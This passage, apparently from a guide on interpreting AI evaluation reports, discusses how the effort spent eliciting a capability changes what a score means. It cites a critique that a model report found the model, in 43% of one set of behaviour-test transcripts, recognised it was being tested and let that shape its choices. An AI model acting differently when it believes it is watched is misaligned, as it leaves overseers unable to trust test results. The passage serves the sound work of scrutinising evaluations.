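| Checks for problems | Staff read every transcript and found no refusals or cheating | Whether the score measures the intended ability |

The row on authors and hours can change how a reader interprets the score. If one chemist reached 76% in an afternoon, a second chemist might well do better. A much better skill would be harder to find if six chemists from different laboratories had worked separately for a month and none had got past 76%.

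A report should also estimate how much the model's awareness of being tested affected the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 on this point. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of behaviour tests, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice. According to cheema, Anthropic said almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. Those tests measured behaviour rather than capability, but a capability score has the same weakness if readers know only that the model noticed the test.
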